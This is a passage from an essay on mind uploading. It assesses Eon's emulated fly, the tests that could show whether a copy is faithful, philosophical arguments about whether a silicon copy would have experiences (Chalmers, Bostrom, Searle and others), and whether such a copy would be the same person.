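Eon's brain model does affect the virtual fly's behavior. The fly eats when a motor neuron called MN9 fires. Shiu and colleagues had already tested MN9 in the bodiless model by activating the sugar-sensing neurons. MN9 fired in all of their simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when they randomly shuffled those strengths. A virtual fly with shuffled strengths would therefore probably not eat, even while standing on the banana.

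Scrambling the wiring shows that this model depends on the real wiring for feeding. It doesn't show whether the behaviour in the video requires a brain model at all. Replacing the model with a script would test that, and a script could almost certainly produce the same behaviour.

Andregg replied in the Verge article that uploading isn't "a binary concept" and has different levels. He is right that success comes in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models similarly. But on their scales, a "minimal brain emulation" needs neurons with several compartments, connections that can grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulators, and Eon's fly has none of these. Shiu, a member of Eon's team, also helped write that standard.

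The Preserving Hope essay objects that if any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one before Eon gave it a body. Someone who believes in levels of uploading could accept that. The bigger problem is that Andregg's announcement didn't specify a level or a test the fly had passed. The more careful technical account describes the fly as a research and demonstration platform, and says Eon is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

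The Carboncopies Foundation proposes to judge emulations by how closely they match the original, not by how well they perform tasks. If a living fly keeps stopping to clean itself on its way to a piece of banana, a virtual fly that goes straight there is better at finding food but a worse match. The match also has to extend to the neurons, since a script could easily imitate the pauses.

### Better controls

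A fairer test of Eon's fly would control the same body with the original brain model, a shuffled version of it, a random signal and a script, then compare each with living flies. The test would need situations in which these controllers were likely to behave differently. Carboncopies suspects that Eon's virtual world is so simple that there is only ever one sensible thing to do.

Testers could mix the sugar with something bitter. In Shiu's model, bitter taste suppresses MN9, and living flies also refuse food that is bitter enough. A body controlled by the three-rule script would eat the mixture. But the script's programmer could add a fourth rule, and then a fifth when somebody found another failure, so the testers would have to finalise every controller before choosing the situations. A brain model that kept behaving like a fly in situations nobody had prepared it for would have an advantage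 the script couldn't easily match.

After the release of the male fly's wiring diagram, people posted videos in which virtual flies appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said that it had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw, but a viewer who watched it play only that song couldn't tell.

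How the connections are scrambled also matters. Shiu and colleagues kept the overall distribution of connection strengths but assigned the strengths at random, which is likely to break almost any specific pathway. A more demanding control would change fewer features at a time, for instance by keeping every strong pathway and shuffling only the weak connections. If behaviour stayed the same, the weak connections would not matter for that behaviour, although they might for another. For a copy of a particular individual, the most informative control would use the wiring of another member of the same species. If a second fly's wiring produced exactly the same behaviour, the test would not have detected anything specific to the first fly.

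Outsiders need the full program to run such controls. In the Verge article, Shahab Bakhtiari, who studies neuroscience and AI in Montreal, says he would have expected a technical report with enough detail about the code and simulation environment for other scientists to reproduce the work.

### What brain models have predicted

Researchers can test a brain model more directly without a body, because a body can mask the model's errors. They can activate or silence a neuron in the model (a perturbation), record the prediction, and check it by doing the same to a living fly. The table gives some of the results that Shiu and colleagues report for the feeding circuits.

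| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of these types triggers feeding | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing the types that feeding on sugar requires reduces it | 3 of 5 |
| Silencing a type reduces the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing a type does not reduce the response to water | 4 of 5 |

The most impressive predictions were ones a researcher could easily have got wrong by looking at the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in flies.

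The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to weakly salty food, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in living flies. The flies responded less to a weak sugar solution but still responded to one twenty times as concentrated. Someone writing a script to reproduce known behaviour would have had no reason to include this effect.

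The model's failures also point to what it leaves out. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so activating a neuron that silences another inhibitory neuron does nothing, because there is no activity to suppress. Shiu and colleagues think this explains why the model wrongly predicted that one cell type, Phantom, couldn't trigger feeding. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea, which seems to depend on small signalling proteins that the model doesn't include.

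Eon's fly uses Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which is silent without input. That is a serious shortcoming if the aim is emulation, because Carboncopies wants a copy's activity to match a living animal's even when the animal isn't performing a task. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so most of its successes are in predicting whether a neuron responds, not when or how much.

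A second approach lets training adjust more of the model's settings. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion. According to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, the model predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the findings of more than two dozen earlier studies. Machine Learning for Science (2024) stresses that the training didn't guarantee this, because it didn't require the model to match recorded activity. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the wiring and the task together determine much of what these neurons do.

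But the recordings came from many different flies. Fly brains are so similar that a model can predict the recordings fairly well without capturing anything unique to any one fly. The generic music teacher who gives many of Ruth's answers raises the same problem.

### Internal signals and individual learning

Some brain activity is so distinctive that a faithful copy should reproduce it without help. A fly's brain contains a kind of compass, a ring of neurons in which one patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. If the virtual fly turned 90 degrees, testers could check whether the patch moved a quarter of the way round the ring. They could then hide all landmarks and see whether the patch stayed in place, which would mean the brain was remembering the fly's direction. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model has already reproduced the compass's activity, so this is a realistic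 test for a simple model. Both Carboncopies and the Preserving Hope essay ask whether Eon's fly has a working compass, and Eon's account doesn't mention one.

Passing would show that the copy works like a fly, since all healthy flies have this compass. To show that it was a copy of one particular fly, researchers would need to find something that only that fly had learned. They could train five flies to avoid one smell and five to avoid another, scan all ten brains, and have a separate team build the copies without knowing how each fly had been trained. Each copy would then choose between the two smells. If the copies were guessing, the chance that at least nine would avoid the correct smell would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

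Eon's fly couldn't take this test because there is no individual whose memories it ought to have. It combines data from several animals, as the Verge article points out, and its visual model is based on a general template. Andregg also acknowledges that it can't form long-term memories because its connections don't change, although a copy with frozen connections could still keep old memories.

### When different settings give the same activity

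A copy could be wrong even if its neurons fired exactly as the original's did in every available recording, because different settings can produce the same activity. Modellers call this the identifiability problem.

A circuit of three neurons is enough to show it. Neurons A and B both send signals to C, and C's firing rate follows the rule

**C = a × A + b × B**

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the connections. In every recording, A and B each fire 10 times a second and C fires 20 times. Any pair of strengths that adds up to 2 will fit:

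| Strength *a* | Strength *b* | C in the recordings | C when B is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | 20 | 30 |

In the first circuit B excites C, in the second it has no effect on C, and in the third it inhibits C. Silencing B for a second would distinguish the three circuits, while another year of recording wouldn't if A and B kept firing together at the same rate.

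Brains have far more settings than this. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often can't determine a model's settings uniquely, so researchers also need to perturb neurons. They describe plans to map how every neuron influences the others in small nervous systems, such as that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Activating each of its 302 neurons once would take 302 experiments. Testing every pair once would take 45,451, and a fly has nearly ten billion pairs.

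A wiring diagram rules out some possibilities. If it shows no connection from B to C, then *b* must be 0, and only the second circuit fits. If it shows that B inhibits C, the first two circuits are impossible, but *a* = 3 with *b* = −1 and *a* = 4 with *b* = −2 both fit. Shiu and colleagues cite studies of worms and crustaceans that found that wiring constrains how a circuit works but does not fully determine it.

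When the recordings fit several settings equally well, the choice between them matters only in situations that the recordings don't cover. If A and B could never fire separately, all three circuits would always do the same thing, and the engineers could use any of them. But suppose Ruth's brain contained the first circuit and her copy contains the third. The copy might talk, remember and play the piano normally until somebody simulated the effect of a sedative that silences B. C would then fire three times as often as it should. Testing the copy's everyday behaviour wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

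### A battery with two levels

Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation both as a network and as a person. They doubt that scientists will always be able to trace the link between neural activity and a person's abilities, so they want the tests at each level to complement each other.

At the network level, testers would measure how often neurons fire, the gaps between firings, how closely neurons fire together, and whether particular patterns recur. They would also compare responses to outside stimulation. A single measure could miss large differences. If one of Ruth's neurons fired ten times a second at even intervals, and the copy's fires ten times in a quick burst and then waits for the rest of the second, the average rate is identical but the gaps between firings differ. Neurons that respond to bursts would react very differently to the two patterns.

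The personal level combines standard psychological tests with tests of Ruth's own memories and skills. In one standard test, the N-back, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever a letter matches the one that appeared N places earlier, so a higher N puts more strain on working memory. Others involve solving mazes, fitting pegs into a board, or naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour.

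The results at the two levels can disagree. If a copy behaves like Ruth but has unfamiliar network activity, it may be a simulation, or the differences may be harmless and within the range her own brain would have shown from day to day. If the network activity matches but the copy plays the piano badly, the fault could be in its virtual hands or in neurons that nobody recorded. Linssen and Koene point out that scientists can't generally decode the meaning of neural firing, so an unusual pattern doesn't show which memory or skill is at risk.

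Testers can check the tests against one another. If a network measure is supposed to reflect working memory, copies that score badly on it should also do badly on the N-back test. If they don't, at least one of the two tests probably measures something else. Testers can also run variants of the same copy with shorter time steps or more precise numbers. If a variant's scores change, the original settings were too coarse for that test. If the scores stay the same, the settings were probably fine enough, though the copy and its variants may share an error that greater computing precision wouldn't fix, such as a missing neuromodulator.

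Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

### When the scan destroys the comparison

The network tests need Ruth's brain activity as well as the copy's, but her brain no longer exists. Testers can compare the copy only with recordings made while she was alive, and they can't silence one of her neurons or try a new stimulus on her. They can still run these experiments on the copy, but they won't know how Ruth's brain would have responded.

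Recordings made before the scan would help a little. Methods that record from outside the skull, such as functional MRI, cover the whole brain but can't distinguish individual neurons. Electrodes can, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that human electrode recordings come only from clinical settings and tiny parts of the brain. If surgeons recorded 200 of Ruth's neurons before she died, they would have recorded about one in every 430 million of her neurons. An independent tester should withhold some of those recordings from the engineers. Otherwise, the engineers could adjust the copy until it matched all 200 neurons and still have the rest wrong.

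Animals allow a much more thorough test. Researchers could record and perturb a mouse's brain, then scan it and have another team build a copy from the scan alone. The copy would have to predict recordings and responses that its builders had never seen. Success would give people some confidence in the copying method when no such comparison is possible. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers first learn how structure determines function in small animals and then apply this to larger brains.

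The method would need many successes, because even if it worked on 50 mice out of 50, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. That estimate would hold only for similar mice and for failures the tests could detect. Applying it to Ruth would also mean assuming that the features that determine how a mouse's neurons behave are enough to determine how a human's behave, even in old age and fatal illness. Tests on other people would be better evidence, especially if those people had agreed to extensive recording before their scans. But the first person scanned couldn't benefit from such tests.

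## Whether a different substrate weakens or removes experience

Ruth's copy could pass every behavioural and network test described so far and still feel nothing. People who expect this usually think that computer chips are the wrong material for a mind, however well the copy works.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) argues that what a system is made of makes no difference to its qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. His principle of organizational invariance holds that two systems with the same functional organisation have exactly the same qualia. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It doesn't include the material of the parts. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share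 this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. Without the requirement of corresponding states, Ruth asleep would count as an isomorph of Ruth awake.

The principle implies that some very strange systems would be conscious. Ned Block imagined organising the population of China to do the work of neurons, and John Searle imagined using water pipes. Both found it absurd that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. He accepts that a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain could conceivably lack experience, and argues only that the laws of nature probably rule it out.

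### Fading qualia

His argument starts from the assumption that a version of Ruth made entirely of chips would feel nothing, and tries to show that this leads to something incredible:

1. Surgeons could replace Ruth's neurons with chips one at a time, and if each chip did exactly what its neuron did, Ruth would remain a functional isomorph of her original self throughout.
2. If the all-chip Ruth feels nothing, then her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually along the way.
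3. It would not vanish suddenly.
4. It would not fade gradually.
5. So the all-chip Ruth has experiences.

Some critics of the first premise doubt that a chip could ever do everything a neuron does. Chalmers answers that the principle covers only functional isomorphs, so it wouldn't be false even if a silicon isomorph were impossible. But in that case, Ruth's family couldn't use the principle to learn anything about her copy.

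Chalmers defends the third premise by arguing that if experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could take Ruth from vividly experiencing a concert to experiencing nothing. Surgeons could then turn her experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. He knows of no fundamental law with a jump like that, and any point chosen for the jump would be arbitrary.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) describes an equation proposed by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez, in which a tiny drop in the number of active neurons makes a vivid state unstable, so that vividness collapses to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Even if it did, vividness would pass through every intermediate value on its way to zero, so it would still fade, only quickly.

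Mogensen has a better defence of sudden disappearance. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until no sentence is left on the page. Ruth's experience might similarly keep presenting a loud concert while whatever carries the experience decays, until nothing is left to carry it. The sudden end of her experience would then be no more mysterious than the disappearance of the sentence.

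The fourth premise has received the most criticism. Suppose half of Ruth's neurons are now chips and her experience has faded. Because she is an isomorph, she still says whatever the original would have said. At a concert she says the trumpets are deafening, but she hears only a distant murmur. She complains of a pounding headache when she feels only a slight twinge. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational, attentive person could be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgment change with it.

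Searle thought Ruth might realise what was happening. In his version, the patient knows she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that her panic would have to exist somewhere. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was calm, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the chips.

Some real patients are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Ruth's reasoning is intact. Block objects that this begs the question, because calling Ruth healthy on the grounds that her functional organisation is unchanged assumes that nothing else matters. If her introspection misreports everything she feels, it is malfunctioning, even though the same pattern of activity was healthy when her brain was all neurons.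 Block's objection weakens Chalmers's argument considerably, because all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences correctly comes from people with ordinary brains.

Mogensen also shows how someone could accept all of Chalmers's views on introspection and still reject the argument. If a sculptor replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, at some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, suppose that hearing the concert is identical to a certain pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, but it never becomes the pattern for hearing a murmur. So there is never a time when Ruth definitely hears a murmur and mistakes it for trumpets.

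This works only if consciousness has vague boundaries and is holistic, meaning that the activity behind one part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. Without holism, surgeons could replace all of Ruth's visual neurons first and leave her blind, with normal hearing and a sincere belief that she could see. Both assumptions are controversial. Chalmers suspects that consciousness has no borderline cases, though he accepts a form of holism. Mogensen adds that many reasons for rejecting holism come from theories on which activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If those theories are right, people may have experiences they can't report, which also undermines the fourth premise.

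Mogensen's argument shows that someone can believe the all-chip Ruth would feel nothing without having to accept that Ruth would be mistaken about her own experience during the replacement. It doesn't show that this belief is true.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, the copy's experiences could be unlike Ruth's. It might see blue where she saw red. Chalmers's second argument is meant to rule this out:

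1. Suppose that the all-chip Ruth sees blue where the original sees red.
2. If surgeons make the replacement in ten equal steps, at least one step must change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue.
3. The surgeons could install the chips for that step as a backup circuit, with a switch between the chips and the neurons they would replace.
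4. Each time somebody flips the switch, the apple on Ruth's table changes colour for her.
5. But her functional organisation stays the same, so she doesn't notice.
6. It is incredible that she could watch the apple closely and not notice, so the supposition is false.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in living neurons change constantly while the neurons continue to function in the same way. If such changes could alter experience without altering function, everyone's experience of colour might already be shifting without anyone noticing.

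In the blog post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) rejects the last step. Ruth could notice the change only if the parts of her brain that make judgments received a different signal. If the signal reaching the front of her brain is exactly the same, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Chalmers needs a link between experience and judgment that doesn't depend on the signal alone, and someone who thinks the material matters has little reason to accept such a link. According to Mogensen, Chalmers once considered the dancing argument the stronger of the two but now prefers the fading argument.

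Chalmers says that if surgeons installed such a switch in his head, he would report no change, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But an isomorph would give that report whether or not its colours had changed, so the report wouldn't help anyone decide whether they had.

Chalmers acknowledges gaps in his argument. Surgeons can't swap circuits that run at different speeds, so the argument doesn't rule out that slowing a mind down would change the colours it sees. It also doesn't rule out very slight differences in experience, or that experience depends on the system's past, since the switch doesn't change Ruth's history. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for the world to work in any of these ways. But the gaps about speed and history apply to Ruth's copy, which may run slowly and began as a scan.

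### Copies that aren't isomorphs

A copy with missing synapses, frozen connections or no neuromodulators isn't a functional isomorph of Ruth, so neither argument applies to it. When discussing Searle's suggestion that silicon implants might slowly paralyse the patient, Chalmers says the principle doesn't apply if the new system doesn't reproduce the old organisation.

The fading argument assumes it is absurd for a mind's experience to change while everything it says and does stays the same. A copy of reduced fidelity could have weaker experience without that absurdity. It could hear music faintly and say so, as a drowsy person might. Or the damage might also affect its introspection, so that it doesn't recognize the loss, as with blind patients who deny their blindness.

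One could extend the arguments to such a copy by adding the premise that small differences in function make at most small differences in experience. Chalmers's objection to sudden jumps in nature gives this some support, but the premise gives no way to tell which differences are small. An anaesthetic can remove experience while leaving every neuron and nearly every connection in place, yet people often remain fully conscious after a stroke has killed millions of neurons. So counting the copy's missing parts would be a poor way to judge its experience.

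It is also less obvious that a program is an isomorph. In the replacement story, a separate chip replaces each neuron. An ordinary computer has far fewer processors than Ruth had neurons, so each processor has to work out the states of many simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers argues that this makes no difference. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow the same rules, then having fewer and fewer of them do the work until one person does it all and keeps written records of every neuron's state. If the marks on paper keep the same causal organisation, he says, the experience remains too. On some theories of consciousness, the separate chips would preserve experience but the single person with written records would not.

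### What an emulation must copy

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of someone's connectome would preserve that person's psychology. He thinks it probably wouldn't:

1. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators.
2. These chemicals affect psychological states.
3. So something below the level of wiring matters to the mind.
4. If it matters because of what it does, an emulation has to model it.
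5. If it matters because of what it is made of, no emulation on a computer will have the same psychology.

For the second step, he cites evidence that neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In nervous systems generally, neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the connectome, and calmness is clearly a psychological state.

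The fourth step describes what Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism. On this view, a copy could be conscious but would be harder to build, because it might have to reproduce detail down to single molecules. The fifth step describes the biological theory of consciousness, which Block defends. Mandelbaum contrasts it with two functionalist theories. In global workspace theory, a state is conscious if it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. In higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious if the mind has a thought about it. A copy running on chips could meet either condition.

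Block's evidence against these theories includes an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked to report all the letters they can remember, they report three or four. But if a cue after the display tells them which row to report, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever row is cued. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, although most of the letters were never available to report, so consciousness can't simply be availability. Other philosophers interpret the experiment differently. Even on Block's interpretation, it is evidence against defining experience by what people can report, but it doesn't show that experience requires living tissue.

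Mandelbaum's evidence about chemicals supports the fourth step much better than the fifth. Drugs show that neuromodulators have effects, but a sufficiently detailed model could include those effects. His argument is therefore effective against a copy made from wiring alone, but much less effective against an exact emulation.

Mandelbaum also argues that losing experience could destroy the rest of a mind. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. On many theories, beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to cause action, so the copy might have no beliefs either. It would be able to calculate, but nobody would know how to motivate it. The copy might also lack Ruth's calm or energy, and he asks whether a "sickly sloth" could duplicate someone full of ideas.

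A crude copy of a piano teacher might realistically lack her desire to play, and her family would soon notice if it sat at the piano and never played. An exact emulation would ask for sheet music, practise for an hour and lose its temper with a slow pupil. Someone could still deny that it wanted to play by arguing that wanting requires feeling, but it would behave just as she did.

### Theories on which the material matters

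Searle's view, biological naturalism, is that brains cause consciousness in the way that stomachs cause digestion. A computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, and in his view a model of Ruth's brain wouldn't feel anything just by running the right program. He accepted that a material other than neurons might produce experience if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he thought a program's structure doesn't give a machine those powers. It is hard to say what those powers are. If a chip affects its neighbours exactly as a neuron does, any power it lacks has no effect on what the brain does.

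The neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently defended a link between consciousness and life. Neurons are living cells that continually rebuild themselves and use energy to stay alive, and he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is. He also traces experience to the way brains regulate the body to keep it alive, whereas a program has no metabolism. Seth presents this link as a serious possibility that he has not proved, and he thinks a more lifelike machine would be a better candidate for consciousness than a conventional computer. If metabolism matters because it changes how neurons signal, engineers could include that effect in the emulation. His view is a reason to doubt an exact emulation's experience only if being alive matters in some other way.

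According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a system's experience depends on how its physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), reflects how much the whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. In a conventional computer, each component directly affects only a few others at a time, so defenders of the theory expect Φ to be tiny whatever software is running. They would expect an exact emulation of Ruth on such a machine to have almost no experience. Under the same theory, separate chips with the same physical connections as her neurons could have a great deal of experience. The theory is much disputed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that it attributes a large amount of consciousness to simple grids of logic gates that do almost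 nothing, and Tononi accepts this consequence.

Hauskeller thinks, without relying on a rival theory, that we have no reason to expect experience in an emulation until we meet a mind in something that isn't a living body. To explain how an exact copy's experiences could still differ from the original's, he compares the two to works of art that look identical but have different meanings. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because such works usually differ in who made them and when. For it to apply to Ruth's copy, her past would have to affect her present experience without leaving any trace in her brain, which is the dependence on history that Chalmers finds implausible. Hauskeller calls this an empirical matter, to be settled by building an emulation and seeing what happens. But building one wouldn't be enough, because an exact emulation would talk like Ruth on any of these theories.

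The table shows what each view would lead us to expect for an exact emulation and for a version of Ruth with one physical chip per neuron.

| View | Exact emulation on an ordinary computer | One chip per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | The same experience as Ruth's | The same experience as Ruth's |
| Global workspace and higher-order thought theories | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle | No experience from the program alone | Only if the chips have the brain's causal powers |
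| Seth | Probably no experience | Doubtful, unless the system is more like a living thing |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no experience | Possibly rich experience |
| Hauskeller | No reason to expect experience, which might differ from Ruth's | The same doubts |

### Quantity of experience

An emulation might also have reduced experience rather than none. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that it makes sense to call one creature "more conscious" than another, which some researchers deny. *Degrees of Consciousness* concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply it does.

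Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes an unusual kind of reduction. He begins with two identical brains in identical pain and asks whether there are two pains or only one. He argues that there are two, since otherwise duplicating a brain in agony would add no suffering. He then assumes, for simplicity, that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines splitting that computer in two:

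1. Current flows through the computer's wires as usual.
2. Somebody imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire.
3. An engineer puts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane is, and divides the other components in the same way.
4. The engineer moves the two halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program in step.

At the end there are two streams of experience. Imagining the plane can't have created the second stream, because it changed nothing. Moving the halves apart only separated machines that were already independent. Bostrom concludes that the insulation created the second stream. Before it was added, current that met a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would run on its own.

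If the engineer fully insulates one section of the computer after another, parts of the experience are duplicated before the whole is. If the insulation is instead everywhere but lets some signals through at random, no particular part has been duplicated, and Bostrom suggests that the whole experience may be duplicated to some degree.

A single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Suppose each gate in Ruth's computer gives the right output 99% of the time. The chance of 1,000 operations in a row without an error is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that, by chance, every gate gives the right output for as long as the copy listens to a song. The machine has gone through the same steps as a perfect one, but it is unclear whether it ran the program.

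Bostrom thinks that whether a computer with unreliable gates ran a program depends on why its gates gave the right outputs. If each gate contains a reliable mechanism that a fault sometimes disables, and no fault occurred, the computer ran the program. If faults did occur and the random outputs happened to be correct, it only mimicked the program. The difficult case is a gate with no reliable mechanism inside, only a basic tendency to be right 99% of the time. Engineers could make such gates gradually worse until their outputs were pure chance, at which point no program would be running. There is no obvious point along the way where the experience would stop, and it can't disappear piece by piece because every gate is equally unreliable.

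Bostrom therefore suggests that the quantity of experience shrinks while its character stays the same. A machine might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience, and a pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any milder. He explains that there would be less pain in the way that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. He also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the program is running.

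In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that our inability to imagine being seven-eighths of a conscious subject is no evidence that it is impossible. They suspect that minds come in whole numbers only because of how typical vertebrates are built.

Bostrom uses his idea that experience can vary in quantity without changing in character against the fading qualia argument. If Ruth's experience shrank only in quantity as the chips went in, she would still hear loud trumpets, so she wouldn't be wrong about anything. Mogensen replies that this only postpones the problem, because if the character of her experience never changes, then either the all-chip Ruth is conscious or her experience disappears suddenly at the last chip. Bostrom could answer that only a minute quantity of experience disappears at the last chip, so there is no large jump.

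A more serious limitation is that Bostrom's cases involve unreliable parts, while Chalmers's chips work perfectly. The cases give no reason to think that replacing a neuron with an equally reliable chip reduces the quantity of experience. Bostrom says only that he has weakened one argument for Chalmers's principle, which may be right for other reasons.

If unreliable parts reduce the quantity of experience, a copy on dependable hardware may have more of it than Ruth did, because living neurons are noisy. That depends on whether the noise is a fault in the program her brain was running or part of the program. Bostrom's view also implies that if an operator ran the copy on two machines in sync, as a precaution against breakdowns, each of its experiences, such as a headache, would occur twice.

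### Whether the copy would notice

If the copy listens to a Schubert quintet, its experience might be poorer than Ruth's would have been. It might have fewer experiences, such as hearing the violins but not the cellos. It might have duller ones, hearing every instrument faintly. Or it might hear exactly what Ruth would have heard, but with a lower quantity of experience in Bostrom's sense.

| Kind of reduction | What the copy hears | Could a functional isomorph notice? | Could a copy of reduced fidelity notice? |
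|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experiences | Some of the instruments | No, if noticing is a functional process | Yes, if it can tell that something is missing |
| Duller experiences | All the instruments, faintly | No, if noticing is a functional process | Yes, if it can compare the music with how it used to sound |
| Lower quantity of experience | Exactly what Ruth would have heard | No | No |

An isomorph of Ruth says and does what she would have, so it would praise the cellos whether or not it heard them. To notice privately that they were missing, it would need a thought that made no difference to how the system works, and Chalmers argues that the system could not have such a thought. So if the substrate alone weakened experience, an exact emulation would still sincerely report that the music was as beautiful as ever.

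A less faithful copy is more likely to report a difference in its experience. If the modellers left out a chemical that normally makes music exciting, the copy might complain that Schubert sounded flat. Ruth, the human original, would have had no reason to say this, so the complaint would be some evidence that the copy's experience is duller. But the fault could also lie in how the copy chooses its words.

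The copy might also fail to notice a change in its experience for ordinary reasons. People whose hearing declines slowly are often unaware of it, but a hearing test can detect the decline because they no longer respond to quiet sounds. The copy's change would be sudden, so it could compare the quintet with its memory of a concert before the scan. But remembering music may use some of the same circuits as hearing it. If those circuits are impaired, the remembered concert will seem just as faint, and the copy will notice no difference. Testers might still find that it was worse than Ruth at telling two similar notes apart.

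No comparison of this kind could reveal a lower quantity of experience, because the quintet and the remembered concert would both sound exactly as they should even to a copy with only 0.3 of a stream. Engineers could estimate the shortfall only from the hardware's reliability, and only if they accepted Bostrom's account.

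## Whether the copy is the same person

Even a copy with experiences as rich as Ruth's might not be Ruth. Before the scan, she would want to know whether she or somebody else with her memories would wake up in the computer. Supporters of uploading usually expect that they themselves would wake up there. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that they have said very little about how that could be possible.

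### The duplication argument

The best-known reason for doubt is that engineers could use the same scan twice:

1. If the engineers can make one copy from Ruth's scan, they can make two, A and B, in the same way and equally like her.
2. A and B are two people.
3. Nothing makes A a better candidate than B, so if A is Ruth, B is Ruth too.
4. If A and B were both numerically identical to Ruth, they would be identical to each other, and there would be only one of them.
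5. So neither A nor B is Ruth.
6. Making B has no effect on A, so if A isn't Ruth when B exists, A wouldn't be Ruth if B didn't exist.
7. So a single copy isn't Ruth either.

The scan is a computer file, so making a second copy would take little extra work. Even if a law of physics prevented anyone from copying a living brain exactly, engineers could still duplicate the file.

A and B are clearly two people once A is practising scales while B is asleep, but they would be two even if their experiences were the same. Walker imagines a thousand copies waking at the same instant in identical rooms. There would already be a thousand of them while their experiences still matched.

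A and B have the same memories and came from the same scan, so if somebody claimed that only A is Ruth, perhaps because her soul went there, nobody could tell which of them had the soul. Walker compares choosing between them to holding a lottery to decide which printed copy of *Hamlet* is the real *Hamlet*.

The claim that B can't affect who A is also seems reasonable. If B runs in another country and A never hears of it, it is hard to see how B could stop A from being Ruth. Most defenders of uploading still reject this claim, or say that being Ruth doesn't require being numerically identical to her.

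### How defenders of uploading reply

On psychological continuity theories, a later person is Ruth if her memories, intentions and character come from Ruth's through an overlapping chain. A single copy meets this condition. Two copies, A and B, would both meet it, so defenders of these theories usually add that the chain must not branch, which means that A is Ruth as long as nobody makes B.

Olson objects that the no-branching rule is arbitrary, because a process that would normally keep Ruth in existence would end her existence just because engineers repeated it on another machine. The result is even stranger if the scan is harmless. Once the copy starts running, both the copy and the woman who was scanned are continuous with Ruth, so by the rule neither of them is Ruth, and she has ceased to exist. Olson adds that if Martians were secretly scanning people from a distance, any of us could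 cease to exist at any moment without anybody noticing.

Defenders can answer that the woman who went home is Ruth because she has Ruth's body. But they have already said that Ruth can survive without her body, so they need to explain why having it matters only when there are two candidates for being Ruth.

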